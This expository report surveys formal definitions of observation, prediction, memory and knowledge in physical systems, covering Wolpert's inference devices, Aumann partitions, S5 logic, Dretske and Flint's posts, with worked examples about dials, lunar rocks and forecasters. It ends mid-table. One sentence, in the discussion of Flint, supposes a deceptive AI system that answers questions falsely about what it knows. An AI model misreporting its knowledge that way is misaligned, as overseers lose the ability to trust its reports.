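# When a physical system observes, predicts or remembers a variable: the formal definitions

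## What is being defined, and the tools for defining it

Physicists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of what it means for a physical system to observe, predict, remember or know a variable. The system may be a thermometer, a strip of film, a computer, an animal or a person with an instrument. A variable is any feature of the world that can take different values, such as the weather at noon or the position of a particle. Each definition sets a condition that the system's physical states must meet for the system to count as having observed, predicted or remembered the variable. The definitions come from several fields, including the foundations of physics, epistemic logic (the formal study of knowledge and belief) and the theory of agents, and they do not agree.

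Observation is hard to define because physical interaction leaves traces almost everywhere. Light that bounces off an object very slightly changes every surface it lands on, so the state of each surface comes to depend on where the object was. People ordinarily ignore nearly all of these traces. On 17 June 2020, the Aston Villa goalkeeper Orjan Nyland carried the ball over his own goal line in a match against Sheffield United, and the referee did not award a goal. Seven cameras around the goal area should have picked up the ball and triggered an alert on the referee's watch. According to the Premier League's *MW30 VAR review*, Nyland, a defender and the goalpost blocked their view of the ball. RTÉ reported that Hawk-Eye, the company that runs the cameras, later acknowledged that the ball had crossed the line. Some of the light that the cameras needed had landed on the goalpost, so in principle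 the post's surface carried a trace of the ball's position when the cameras had too little information to locate it. Yet nobody would say that the post saw the goal, while people would ordinarily say that the cameras see goals. A definition of observation has to explain this difference or show that it is not a real one.

### The order of events

Suppose a dial shows either "cloudy" or "clear", and the variable is the weather over Greenwich at noon. If the dial's reading at 11 o'clock matches the weather at noon, it has, loosely speaking, predicted the weather. If its reading at 1 o'clock matches, it has either observed the weather or remembered it, depending on when someone set it up. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, describes each process by three moments: when the apparatus is set up, when the variable has the value in question, and when the answer appears.

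| | Set-up | Weather | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 11:00 | 12:00 | 1:00 |
| Prediction | 10:00 | 12:00 | 11:00 |
| Recollection | 1:00 | 12:00 | 1:05 |

In the recollection example, the apparatus has already recorded many features of the world, and at 1 o'clock a user asks it about one of them. The clock times distinguish the examples of observation, prediction and recollection, but Wolpert's formal condition does not use them and is the same for all three processes.

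In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) define retrodiction and prediction relative to the interaction between the observing system and its object. A system retrodicts if its state after the interaction carries information about the object before it, and predicts if that state carries information about the object afterwards. A repeatable measurement does both, but a system can do one without the other because the interaction may disturb the object. For example, a cold thermometer cools a thimbleful of hot water, so its reading matches the water's final temperature. Working out the initial temperature requires knowing how cold the thermometer was beforehand and how heat passes between the two. More generally, Gonda and colleagues argue that a record alone does not determine what the observer knows, because the inference also depends on background information about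 the interaction and the measuring system's possible initial states.

Control is a fourth relation between a system and a variable. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees at 11 o'clock and the room is at 20 degrees at noon, the setting matches the later temperature as a good forecast would, but here the setting causes the temperature. Wolpert counts a device as controlling a variable only if its settings can force the variable to take each of its values and the device also gives the correct answer about the value it has forced. If the device can force the values but its answer may be wrong, he calls this semi-control.

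### Histories, variables and probes

A dial that reads "cloudy" on a cloudy day may be stuck. To rule that out, we have to consider what it would have shown in different weather, so the definitions must cover courses of events other than the actual one. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) starts from a set U of histories. A history is a course of events for the whole universe, across all time, that the laws of physics allow. A variable is a function that assigns a value to each history in U. The weather at noon is a variable. So are the dial's reading at 11, since the dial is part of the universe too, and the question in a person's mind when she looks at the dial.

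Suppose U contains only twenty histories. The sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon in ten of them and clear in the other ten, and the dial is right in nine of each ten.

| | Cloudy at noon | Clear at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Dial reads "cloudy" at 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Dial reads "clear" at 11 | 1 | 9 |

Every variable sorts the histories into non-overlapping groups, one for each of its values. This sorting is called a partition. The weather partitions the twenty histories into the two columns of the table, and the dial partitions them into the two rows. Learning a variable's value tells you which group contains the actual history. If every row lay entirely in one column, the reading would determine the weather, and mathematicians would say that the dial's partition refines the weather's partition. In the table, one history in each row is in a different column from the rest, so a reading of "cloudy"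 is consistent with ten histories, nine with cloud at noon and one without.

Claims about what a system can know depend on which histories U includes. Wolpert's example of observation includes only histories in which the agent is alive and of sound mind, considers a question about the variable and answers it. He treats any prior knowledge the agent relies on as already built into the set. If we exclude the two histories in which the dial errs, perhaps because somebody has just checked its battery, the same dial becomes infallible. It therefore matters which histories each proposal leaves out.

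Gonda and colleagues define variables on the possible states of a system at a single moment. Their example is whether a particle's position equals zero, which assigns "yes" or "no" to every state of the particle. Such a variable is easy to translate into the framework that uses histories, because each history passes through exactly one state at any given moment.

A yes-or-no question like this, about one value of a variable, is called a probe. Wolpert writes it as a function that equals 1 if the variable has that value and −1 otherwise. The weather in the example has two probes, "Is it cloudy at noon?" and "Is it clear at noon?". A display that can show any whole number from 0 to 1000 has 1001 probes. Because the answer to a probe is always one of two values, whatever the variable measures, one can check any device's answers against any variable without first matching their scales. Wolpert's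 own model of an agent, the inference device, is a pair of functions on U, one for the question and one for the answer.

### Mutual information

When some histories are more likely than others, we need to weight them instead of just counting them. A probability distribution over U gives each history a weight, and the joint probability of a reading and a kind of weather is the total weight of the histories that have both. If the twenty histories are equally likely, the four joint probabilities are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45.

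The mutual information between two variables is the average reduction in uncertainty about one of them from learning the other. For a variable with two values, the usual measure of uncertainty is the binary entropy function, which MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, writes as

H₂(x) = x log(1/x) + (1 − x) log(1/(1 − x)),

where x is the probability of one of the values. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat. Before anyone looks at the dial, both kinds of weather have probability 0.5, and H₂(0.5) is exactly 1 bit. After a look, whichever way the dial reads, there remains a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong:

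H₂(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bit.

The mutual information is the difference, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bit, or about 0.37 nat. A dial that is right 90 per cent of the time removes a little over half of the uncertainty. The figure is the same whether somebody reads the dial at 11 or at 1. MacKay's noisy disk drive, which flips one stored bit in ten, has the same structure. He treats storage as communication with a later time, so the arithmetic applies to both memory and forecasts.

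Mutual information can change while the rate of correct answers stays the same. In a place where nine noons in ten are cloudy, the same dial is still right nine times in ten but carries only 0.21 bit, because there is less uncertainty to remove. A dial stuck on "cloudy" would also be right nine times in ten there, but it would carry no information. The encyclopedia article *Mutual information* notes that the measure is also symmetric, so the dial carries as much information about the weather as the weather does about the dial. It therefore does not distinguish a thermometer, which responds to the temperature, from a thermostat, which sets it.

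Wolpert objects to mutual information as a measure of accuracy because it can be as high for a device that is always wrong as for one that is always right. If the two labels on a perfect dial are swapped, the dial reads "clear" before every cloudy noon and "cloudy" before every clear one. It still partitions the histories in the same way, and its mutual information with the weather is still 1 bit, the maximum. Anyone who knew of the swap could still use the dial to predict the weather. The definitions differ on whether that is enough for the dial itself to count as predicting it.

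### What the definitions demand

The proposals combine five requirements in different ways: accuracy, reliability across possible histories, answers that depend on the question, accessibility to a user, and use in action.

Accuracy means that the system's state or answer matches the actual value of the variable. A definition based on mutual information alone doesn't require accuracy, as the dial with swapped labels shows. Reliability extends the match to other histories, to exclude luck, but definitions differ on how far it must extend. A definition may require only a high average. Wolpert's basic condition is stricter and requires that, for each probe, some set-up of the device gives the correct answer in every history with that set-up. A dial that errs in one history out of ten under every set-up fails this condition, and redundancy would make errors rarer without eliminating them. MacKay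 calculates that reading about sixty copies of a disk drive that flips one bit in ten, and taking a majority vote, reduces the error rate to 10⁻¹⁵, which is low enough for a commercial drive but still not zero. Similarly, Hawk-Eye had covered more than 9,000 matches before it failed at Villa Park, where the ball was hidden from its cameras more thoroughly than the company had ever seen.

The other three demands are more openly disputed. Wolpert ties knowledge to the ability to answer questions, so someone who knows that the sky is cloudy can answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. This does not require a mind. One of his examples contains only hardware, with the question specified by the configuration of the apparatus and a single bit as the output. He concedes that the condition is loose, since a device counts as answering a question correctly even where its set-up would naturally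 stand for a different one. Gonda and colleagues do not require questions. In their model, a system knows a property if its record entails that property. *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) and the discussion beneath it give a practical reason to avoid questions. Flint would like to establish what an AI system knows by examining its internals, because a deceptive system could answer falsely.

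Papers also disagree about how much a system needs to count as an observer. *The trouble with recording devices* (2026) accepts any physical system whose internal state mirrors the outside world. *The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2026) sets three conditions, the first of which is a physical record of outcomes, and holds that scientific observation needs informational structure that extends over time. *Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* (2026) requires the most, namely input and output interfaces, memory, clocks and units for processing information and language, but it describes this as an ideal and allows dogs, plants and even rocks as lesser cases.

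Accessibility concerns the person or mechanism that reads the state. Wolpert's 2007 paper counts the scientist who interprets the apparatus as part of the observing device. If a video of a falling tree exists only in encrypted form and the scientist cannot decrypt it, watching it does not count as observing that the tree fell. Others locate knowledge in the object, whether or not anyone can extract it. One commenter on Flint's post is willing to say that an ordinary rock has knowledge of everything that has left a mark on its microscopic structure. Flint replies that he is looking for information that a system is ready to act on.

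Flint gives one example that supports this demand for use and one that opposes it. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* he compares two go-karts. One builds a model of the turn ahead and steers by it. The other drives straight until it hits a wall, while an onboard recorder stores all its sensor data. The second kart has higher mutual information with the track. But if someone replaced the right turn ahead with a left turn at the last moment, the second kart would drive exactly as if the left turn had always been there, whereas the first would take the turn badly because it had already committed to turning right. Flint regards this as a reason to require use. His opposing example is a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline. The ship sinks and nobody ever steers by the map, but he argues that it would be strange to deny that the map was knowledge while the crew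 was drawing it.

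## A rock on the Moon: knowledge as correlation with the world

In the oldest formal definitions of knowledge, a system in a given state knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible history in which the system is in that state. The system need not answer questions about the fact, be aware of it, work it out or use it. Under the simplest versions of this definition, a rock on the Moon can know whether it is in sunlight.

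### Partitions and possible worlds

The game theorist Robert Aumann expressed the condition in terms of partitions. In Wolpert's presentation, an event is a set of histories, such as all those with no clouds over London on a certain day. An agent's knowledge is a partition of U, the set of all histories, into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. If the actual history is u, and K(u) is the group containing it, the agent knows that an event E has happened if E contains every history in that group, written K(u) ⊆ E.

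Wolpert objects that under this definition we can group histories by the temperature of a lunar rock. Suppose U contains only ten histories, and we look at the rock at the same moment in each.

| Rock's temperature | In sunlight | In darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 °C | 4 | 0 |
| Between −50 °C and 50 °C | 1 | 1 |
| Below −50 °C | 0 | 4 |

Every history in the top row is sunlit, so a rock above 50 °C knows that it is in sunlight. A rock below −50 °C knows that it is in darkness. A rock in between doesn't know either way, because in one history in the middle row it is warming up after sunrise and in the other it is cooling down after sunset. The rock therefore knows whether it is in sunlight in eight histories out of ten. By the same standard, the dial that shows the Greenwich weather correctly nine times in ten never knows the weather, because each of its readings is consistent with both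 cloud and clear sky.

As with the dial, the result depends on which histories U includes. If we add a history in which the exhaust of a landing spacecraft heats the rock during the lunar night, a hot rock no longer knows that it is in sunlight, only that it is either in sunlight or heated by something else.

Philosophers usually state the condition in terms of possible worlds. In the approach Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, an agent knows whatever holds in all the worlds it considers possible. A Kripke structure represents this as a graph, with lines joining each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. If the lines divide the worlds into separate groups, with every world in a group joined to every other in that group, the graph is equivalent to Aumann's partition.

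Knowledge defined in this way obeys a system of logic called S5. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses list its rules in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. Whatever an agent knows is true. The agent knows the consequences of what it knows, and it knows everything that is true in all possible cases. If it knows something, it knows that it knows it, and if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. For example, at 0 °C the rock doesn't know whether it is in sunlight. This is true in both histories in its group, so the rock knows that it doesn't know.

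### Runs and views

Halpern and Moses apply the idea to networks of processors that exchange messages. A run is one complete execution of the network, and a point is a moment in a run. At each point, every processor has a view, which is the part of its past or present that the modeller chooses to count. A processor knows a fact at a point if the fact holds at every point where the processor has the same view. Halpern and Moses later developed the approach with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi in the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995).

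What a processor knows depends on how we define its view. If its view is its complete history of messages and clock readings, it never forgets, and at 4 o'clock it knows that it once knew it was 3 o'clock. If its view is only its current internal state, two different pasts may lead to the same state, and the processor no longer knows which of them occurred. The same choice arises for the rock, because its temperature distinguishes day from night but its mass does not. The commenter duck_master, who attributes knowledge to ordinary rocks, similarly suggests that a rock considered as a large-scale object knows roughly what chemicals it is made of, but considered in full quantum detail it also knows about human affairs.

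This definition is useful because what a processor should do often depends on what might have happened as well as on what did. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two separated generals who will win only if they attack together. They communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the message arrives. A's view is the same as it would be if the enemy had captured the messenger, so A does not know that General B knows the plan. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives, but B does not know that A received it. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge. To guarantee a joint attack, the generals would need common knowledge, meaning that both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

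No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. If no message arrives, B does not know of the attack. Suppose k messages cannot guarantee a joint attack but k + 1 can. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it did not. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and k messages would also guarantee a joint attack, which contradicts the assumption.

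### Machines that store no sentences

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, describes the prevailing view among AI researchers at the time that a machine knows a fact if its state encodes a sentence expressing the fact, or if it can derive such a sentence from others that it encodes. He contrasts this with an approach he calls situated automata, which analyses knowledge as a relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment over time. The designer uses logic to describe the machine. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, point out that knowledge defined this way can satisfy the rules of S5 without the machine storing any formulas.

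A simple robot starts at position 0 on a track, moves forward by at most one position at a time, and has to stop somewhere from 2 to 4. Its only information is the current reading of a sensor that may be off by one position in either direction. The designer writes the rule "stop as soon as you know that you are in the target area". A reading of 2 is consistent with position 1, which is too early, so the robot continues. A reading of 3 means that it is at 2, 3 or 4, so it stops. A robot that stops at readings of 3 or more never gets to position 5, because the sensor always reads at least 3 at position 4. A reading of 4 therefore also means that the robot is in the target area, and the rule reduces to "stop if the sensor reads 3 or more". The finished robot contains no statement about its position and does no reasoning, yet the designer can prove that it stops exactly when it knows it is in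 the target area.

The robot's rule is a small knowledge-based program, which specifies actions in terms of what agents know. Such programs are hard to turn into working machines because what the robot knows depends on which runs are possible, and which runs are possible depends on what the program makes the robot do. Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, study a variant of these programs designed to reduce this difficulty. They search for an implementation through a sequence of model-checking problems, in which a computer tests whether a given system satisfies a given formula.

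Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, describe Ruler, a programming language that automates part of the work. The programmer writes rules about how the world behaves and chooses the conditions to track. The compiler then produces a circuit that updates its state in constant time at every clock tick, so that the state keeps matching those conditions. They avoided stored sentences because deriving facts from a database, and keeping the database consistent with a changing world, was often too slow for a robot that had to respond immediately.

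### Signals, certainty and error

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a probabilistic version in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal carries the information that something is the case if the probability of that fact is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given the receiver's prior knowledge alone. If the ten histories in the table are equally likely, a temperature above 50 °C raises the probability of sunlight from 0.5 to 1, so the rock's heat carries the information that it is in sunlight. A reading of "cloudy" on the Greenwich dial raises the probability of cloud only from 0.5 to 0.9, so in Dretske's sense it does not carry the information that the sky is cloudy, even though the dial has 0.531 bit of mutual information with the weather.

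Dretske insisted on certainty because he wanted information to survive copying. Suppose he had set the threshold at 0.9, and that one dial is right nine times in ten and a second dial copies it correctly nine times in ten. The second dial is right if neither step goes wrong or if both do, so its probability of being right is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, which is below the threshold even though each step meets it. Rosenschein and Michal Irani met a related problem when they extended situated automata to probabilities. As Rosenschein and Kaelbling explain, a condition may be very probable given the state of one component but very improbable given the states of the others as well. Certainty avoids this, because if the rock is in sunlight in every history in which it is hot, no further reading can make sunlight less probable when the rock is hot.

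Few real instruments are completely reliable. Dretske answered that we take some conditions for granted when we use an instrument, such as that its parts work. This means that U excludes histories in which any of those parts are broken.

Requiring certainty also makes it hard to explain mistakes. If a state represents only what it makes certain, it can never represent anything false. When a faulty dial reads "cloudy" under a clear sky, its reading carries at most the true information that either the sky is cloudy or the dial is faulty. Partitions have the same limitation, since the actual history always belongs to its own group.

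Dretske first suggested that an internal state acquires its meaning while an animal or person is learning, when the state occurs only in the right conditions. Later, he said, it can also occur in the wrong ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1984 that if the wrong conditions would also have produced the state during learning, it was never a sign of the right conditions alone. In 1986 Dretske appealed to biological function instead. His example was a kind of marine bacterium with internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets guide it down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to it. If someone moves it to the southern hemisphere, the magnets guide it up into that water, and it dies. If their function is to indicate water with little oxygen, they are now misrepresenting where that water is. But Dretske recognised that one could also describe their function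 as indicating the direction of the magnetic field, in which case they are still working correctly.

For Dretske, a person knows a fact if the information that it is true causes or sustains the person's belief in it. A rock in sunlight carries the information that it is in sunlight, but it does not know this because it has no beliefs.

### Two large primes

The partition definition also greatly overstates what agents that do have beliefs know. In Wolpert's example, someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and truthfully tells an agent the product. Suppose instead that the primes are small and the product is 8,051. Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so the primes are 83 and 97 in every history with that product. By this definition, an agent that knows the product therefore also knows the factors, without doing any arithmetic. The same holds for primes hundreds of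 digits long, whether or not the agent has a computer.

If K(u) lies inside E, and E lies inside a larger event E′, then K(u) lies inside E′, so the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. This is the problem of logical omniscience. Mathematical truths hold in every history, so every agent knows all of them. Halpern and Moses note that even a processor with the same view at every point knows whatever is true at all points. Under this definition, the lunar rock therefore knows whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true. In 2021 duck_master guessed instead that a rock could know this only if it had a proof physically inscribed on it.

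One response is to accept all this as an outside observer's description. Halpern and Moses think there is no single correct definition of a processor's knowledge. They use views to describe the information available to a processor, whether or not it is aware of that information or has calculated anything from it. Such a broad definition is useful in proofs of impossibility, because if two generals cannot coordinate their attack even when they instantly work out every consequence of every message, less capable generals cannot either. But it is a serious weakness in claims about what a system can do, because a codebreaker who "knows" the factors of a large number in this sense may still be unable to read the message they protect.

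The other response is to add conditions. Halpern and Moses accept that a definition of knowledge often has to take account of computing power when knowledge is supposed to correspond to action. They also give a more general definition, in which a processor's history determines a list of facts that it believes, and the beliefs count as knowledge if they are always true. The list could include 8,051 and omit its factors, 83 and 97. But the modeller has to decide what goes on the list, so the definition allows for limited reasoners without explaining what limits them. Wolpert mentions other proposals, such as limiting the agent's computing power, assuming that it reasons illogically, or letting it consider impossible worlds, and he finds none of them broadly convincing. Even with a limit on computing power, the rock would still count as knowing about sunlight, because that involves no calculation.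 Wolpert excludes the rock because it cannot answer questions.

### Flint's four attempts

Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, looks for a physical test of whether knowledge is accumulating in a given region of a closed physical system. The test must not assume in advance that the region contains an agent or a computer. Flint considers four definitions and rejects each because of a counterexample.

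The first definition, resemblance, is too narrow. Under this definition, a region accumulates knowledge if it comes to look more like the system as a whole, as a sheet of paper does when someone draws a map on it. But a computer can store the same map as a string of zeros and ones, which looks nothing like a coastline.

Mutual information, his second candidate, solves this problem because it does not depend on how the region encodes the map. His counterexample to this candidate is a rock in orbit, which has an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs because light from the Earth leaves tiny traces on it. Nobody has a practical way of reading these traces, whereas anyone with a thermometer could find out the one fact that the lunar rock's temperature reflects.

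The third definition therefore counts only information at a level where the system behaves predictably. The electrons in a memory chip can be arranged in many ways, but engineers group these arrangements into zeros and ones, and the current bits are enough to predict the next bits. Flint calls such a grouping a digital abstraction layer. Traces of light in a rock are not part of such a layer, so they no longer count. But under this definition, a video camera that records everything would accumulate much more knowledge than a person who forgets most of what she sees and builds a useful model from the rest. Processing a recording cannot increase its mutual information with the scene, and usually reduces it. The two primes raise the same difficulty. Their product already contains all the information in the factors, so extracting them does not count as gaining knowledge, whether it is measured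 by mutual information or with a partition.

Flint's last candidate is effect on action. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* he describes a computer searching the sky for a satellite, with enough power to transmit to it only once. At first it would do about equally well wherever the satellite was. As it narrows down the position, it would do worse if the satellite turned out to be somewhere else. Flint proposes to measure knowledge by this loss of flexibility. We would move an agent into a different environment in the middle of its task and compare its performance with how it would have done there from the start. The more the move worsens its performance, the more it knew about the original environment. The test gives the right answer for his go-karts but fails for the ship that sinks with its map, because nobody ever acts on the map.

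One reader, Pattern, did not see the ship example as a serious problem, because information can be lost when its owner dies. Flint replied that if his robot vacuum were building a model of human psychology, he would want to know before it acted on that model. Charlie Steiner suggested that we call the map knowledge because we expect other people to be able to read maps, so any test for knowledge would need a model of who might read the map. Flint ended the sequence without a definition that satisfied him.

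John Wentworth, replying to the post on action, proposed treating ignorance as a restriction on choice. A medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to work them the same way. If someone gives him a paper with a different symbol for each kind, he can treat them differently. This adds actions to Aumann's partition, because each group contains the worlds in which the agent must act the same way. It also suggests a way to handle the ship. The map gave the crew choices they would not otherwise have had, even though they drowned before making any. A rock's temperature gives it no such choices, because a rock cannot choose.

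## An observer of the sky: knowledge as answering questions correctly

Wolpert excludes the lunar rock because it cannot answer questions, and his model of an agent, the inference device, makes that requirement precise.

### Setup and conclusion

An inference device is a pair of functions (X, Y), each of which assigns a value to every history in U. The setup function X gives the state in which the device starts its task, including the question to be answered. The conclusion function Y gives the answer, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", and each answer must occur in at least one history.

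Let Γ be a variable with at least two values, and let δᵧ be the probe that asks whether Γ has the value γ. The device weakly infers Γ if

for every value γ there is a setup x such that, in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) = δᵧ(Γ(u)).

In other words, whichever value we ask about, some way of setting up the device guarantees the correct answer. (Strong inference, which this report takes up with the limits on devices, concerns whether one device can emulate another.)

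Suppose that at 10 o'clock a forecaster considers a question about the sky over Greenwich at noon, and answers it at 11. U contains four histories.

| History | Question (X) | Sky at noon (Γ) | Answer (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Will it be cloudy?" | Cloudy | Yes |
| 2 | "Will it be cloudy?" | Clear | No |
| 3 | "Will it be clear?" | Cloudy | No |
| 4 | "Will it be clear?" | Clear | Yes |

In histories 1 and 2 she answers correctly whether it will be cloudy, and in histories 3 and 4 she answers correctly whether it will be clear. She therefore weakly infers the state of the sky. Wolpert gives a variant in which she says "no" in history 1. Asked about cloud, she now says "no" whatever happens. Asked about a clear sky, she says "no" under cloud and "yes" under a clear sky, which are both wrong as answers about cloud. Neither setup guarantees a correct answer about cloud, so with one wrong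 answer she no longer weakly infers the state of the sky.

A forecaster who is sometimes wrong fails the condition, so Wolpert also defines a graded measure, given a probability distribution over the histories. For each probe, we multiply the device's answer by the correct answer, which gives 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, and take the average under the setup that makes it highest. We then average over the probes. A forecaster who is right nine times in ten on both questions scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and one who tosses a coin scores 0. If every history has nonzero probability, only a device that weakly infers the variable scores 1.

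### The scientist and the apparatus

Wolpert's 2007 paper describes the parts of an observing system in more detail. At 11 o'clock a scientist points a camera at the sky, and at noon the camera takes a picture. At 1 o'clock a screen displays the picture, and the scientist looks at it and answers the question she has in mind at that moment, such as "Was it cloudy?" Four functions on U describe the configuration of the camera (χ), the display (ζ), her question (Q) and her answer (Y). She has observed the sky successfully if a single configuration of the camera lets her correctly answer every question of the form "Did the sky have this value?"

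The scientist's role is to give the display a meaning. Wolpert argues that without her, the display is only a pattern physically coupled to the sky. He contrasts this with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which he says observation requires only a relationship between the state of the apparatus and the variable.

Wolpert turns this system into an inference device by combining χ and Q into the setup function X. The setup then covers two times, since it includes the camera at 11 and the scientist's brain at 1. The definition does not include the display, which he calls a conduit that carries information into her brain.

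His hardware-only version replaces the scientist's question with another setting of the apparatus. For example, a light sensor might have a switch with positions marked "cloudy?" and "clear?", and a lamp that means "yes" when it is on. In the "cloudy?" position the lamp comes on if the noon sky is dim, and in the "clear?" position it comes on if the sky is bright. This sensor weakly infers the state of the sky just as the forecaster does, but someone must choose its question before noon, whereas the scientist can look at a single photograph and ask any question about it.

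Prediction and memory have the same structure. To predict the noon sky, the scientist loads a simulation into a computer at 10 a.m. and reads its output at 11 a.m. To remember it, she searches an archive of recordings at 1 p.m. for the picture taken at noon. In both cases she needs a configuration that lets her answer every question about the noon sky correctly. How the computer calculates and how the archive stores its pictures don't matter. Even a computer that finishes its forecast at 3 p.m. can satisfy the condition.

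Control requires more than weak inference. A device controls Γ if, for every probe δ and each answer b, some setup guarantees that Y = δ(Γ) = b. Every device that controls a variable therefore also weakly infers it. For example, the operator of a planetarium can control the sky on its dome, which nobody can do for the sky over Greenwich. If we ask her whether the dome is cloudy, or whether it is clear, she can set the dome to make either "yes" or "no" the correct answer, and then give that answer.

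### Three histories

Wolpert reduces weak inference to an example with three histories and no physical story at all.

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Variable Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 (yes) | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 (no) | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 (no) | 2 |

The variable has two values, so the device needs setup 1 for the question "Is it 1?" and setup 2 for "Is it 2?". Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c. In history a, the variable is 1 and the device outputs "yes". In history c, the variable is 2 and the device outputs "no". Setup 1 therefore guarantees a correct answer to "Is it 1?" without determining what that answer will be. Wolpert notes that this is typical of observation, because pointing a camera at the sky doesn't determine what the picture will show.

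Setup 1 gives the wrong answer to "Is it 2?" in both histories, so we need setup 2 for that question. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the variable is 1 and the device's answer, "no", is correct. The device therefore weakly infers the variable.

Setup 2 succeeds only because U contains no history in which the device has that setup and the variable is 2. Suppose we add such a history. If the device's answer there is still "no", the inference fails. If its answer is "yes", the inference holds, and the device can now recognise both values. The original table is the same for both devices because they differ only in a history it omits.

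### Credit for the wrong question

The definition requires only that a suitable setup exists for each probe, so Wolpert accepts that a correct answer counts even if the device gives it by accident.

Suppose the forecaster is always wrong. When she considers whether it will be cloudy, she says "no" before a cloudy noon and "yes" before a clear one, which are the correct answers to "Will it be clear?". Likewise, her answers to "Will it be clear?" are the correct answers to "Will it be cloudy?". For each probe we can choose the opposite question, so she weakly infers the sky perfectly. Wolpert's objection to mutual information therefore also applies to his own condition when the variable has only two values. In this example, a third value removes the problem. If the sky may be blue, grey or red and she is always wrong about whether it is blue, she says "yes" under both grey and red skies, and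 no question about a single colour has those correct answers.

If the scientist misreads the display but a fault in the camera exactly cancels the error, Wolpert still counts the two together as inferring the variable.

A device can even satisfy the definition by answering "no" to every question we ask. Suppose there are three histories, with a blue, a grey and a red sky, and that the device has a different setup in each. It answers "no" in the blue and grey histories and "yes" in the red one. For "Is it blue?" we choose the setup that occurs only under the grey sky, and for "Is it grey?" the one that occurs only under the blue sky. For "Is it red?" either of these will do. The answer is "no" each time, which is correct. Wolpert uses a similar construction to prove that for any variable with at least three values, on a countable set of histories, some device weakly infers it. But in this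 example the setup already reveals the colour of the sky, so anyone who could choose the right setup would not need the answer.

Wolpert defends the looseness by treating weak inference as a minimum. He argues that observation and knowledge require at least the ability to answer such questions correctly, so a limit on weak inference is also a limit on anything stricter. The definition does not require that anyone can act on the answer, which was the point of Flint's last attempt, and it even allows the device to be the whole universe.

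The 2007 paper also defines a stricter kind of device, which Wolpert calls self-aware. It has a separate function Q, which gives the question that the device's answer is meant to address. Every combination of a question and an answer must occur in some history. The device is infallible if, in every history u, its answer Y(u) is correct for its own question, so that Y(u) = [Q(u)](u). If we record the always-wrong forecaster's question in this way, she is no longer infallible, because her answers are correct only for the question she did not ask. Gonda and colleagues see a parallel with their own model, where an observer needs background information to interpret its record.

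### The rock and its reader

Suppose a lunar rock is hot in every sunlit history and cold in every dark one. Under the partition definition, it always knows whether it is in sunlight. To test it as an inference device, we can count "hot" as "yes" and "cold" as "no". The rock then answers "Is it lit?" correctly in every history, but it always answers "Is it dark?" incorrectly, because it is hot when the answer is "no" and cold when the answer is "yes".

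No choice of setup can fix this. Whether we let X be the rock's position, the time of day, or even whether the sun is up, the answer is still the opposite of the one we need. The rock fails because it tracks sunlight perfectly and can do nothing else, so its one output would have to mean both "yes, it is lit" and "no, it is not dark".

A reader of the rock can use two conventions. When she wants to know if the rock is lit, she takes "hot" to mean "yes". When she wants to know if it is dark, she takes "cold" to mean "yes". If the setup is her convention and the conclusion is her answer, the rock and the reader together weakly infer sunlight. They are also an infallible self-aware device, because either answer can follow either question and the answer is always correct. A thermometer wired to a lamp could replace the person, with a switch that sets whether the lamp lights for "hot" or for "cold".

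The observer's boundary is unclear in this arrangement, because the rock supplies all the information about the sun and the reader supplies all the ability to answer different questions. Wolpert allows us to expand the agent to include whatever apparatus she needs, so the rock and the reader count as one device. But the formal definition contains only the reader's convention and her answer. It leaves out the rock's temperature, which serves as the display ζ. X, Y and Γ could be exactly the same if the reader ignored the rock and looked at the sun. We can therefore use weak inference to show that a system containing the reader can answer questions about sunlight, but not to identify which parts of the system are responsible.

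Wolpert considers an alternative definition in which the output represents the variable's value directly. Under this definition, a device infers Γ if some setup and some translation φ guarantee that φ(Y) = Γ. The rock would pass without a reader, since φ could translate "hot" as "lit" and "cold" as "dark". Here φ interprets the output in place of the reader, but it is not part of any physical system. Wolpert finds the definition unsatisfying because it does not fix the translation in advance, and so leaves open how the physical output represents the variable.

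Requiring questions still does not exclude every rock. Real rocks warm up slowly, so in the earlier example with ten histories, the rock was at an in-between temperature once just after sunrise and once just after sunset. Suppose the answer is "yes" above 50 °C and "no" otherwise, and the setup is whether the sun has just risen.

| Setup | Sunlight | Answer | Number of histories |
|---|---|---|---|
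| Sun has not just risen | Lit | Yes | 4 |
| Sun has not just risen | Dark | No | 5 |
| Sun has just risen | Lit | No | 1 |

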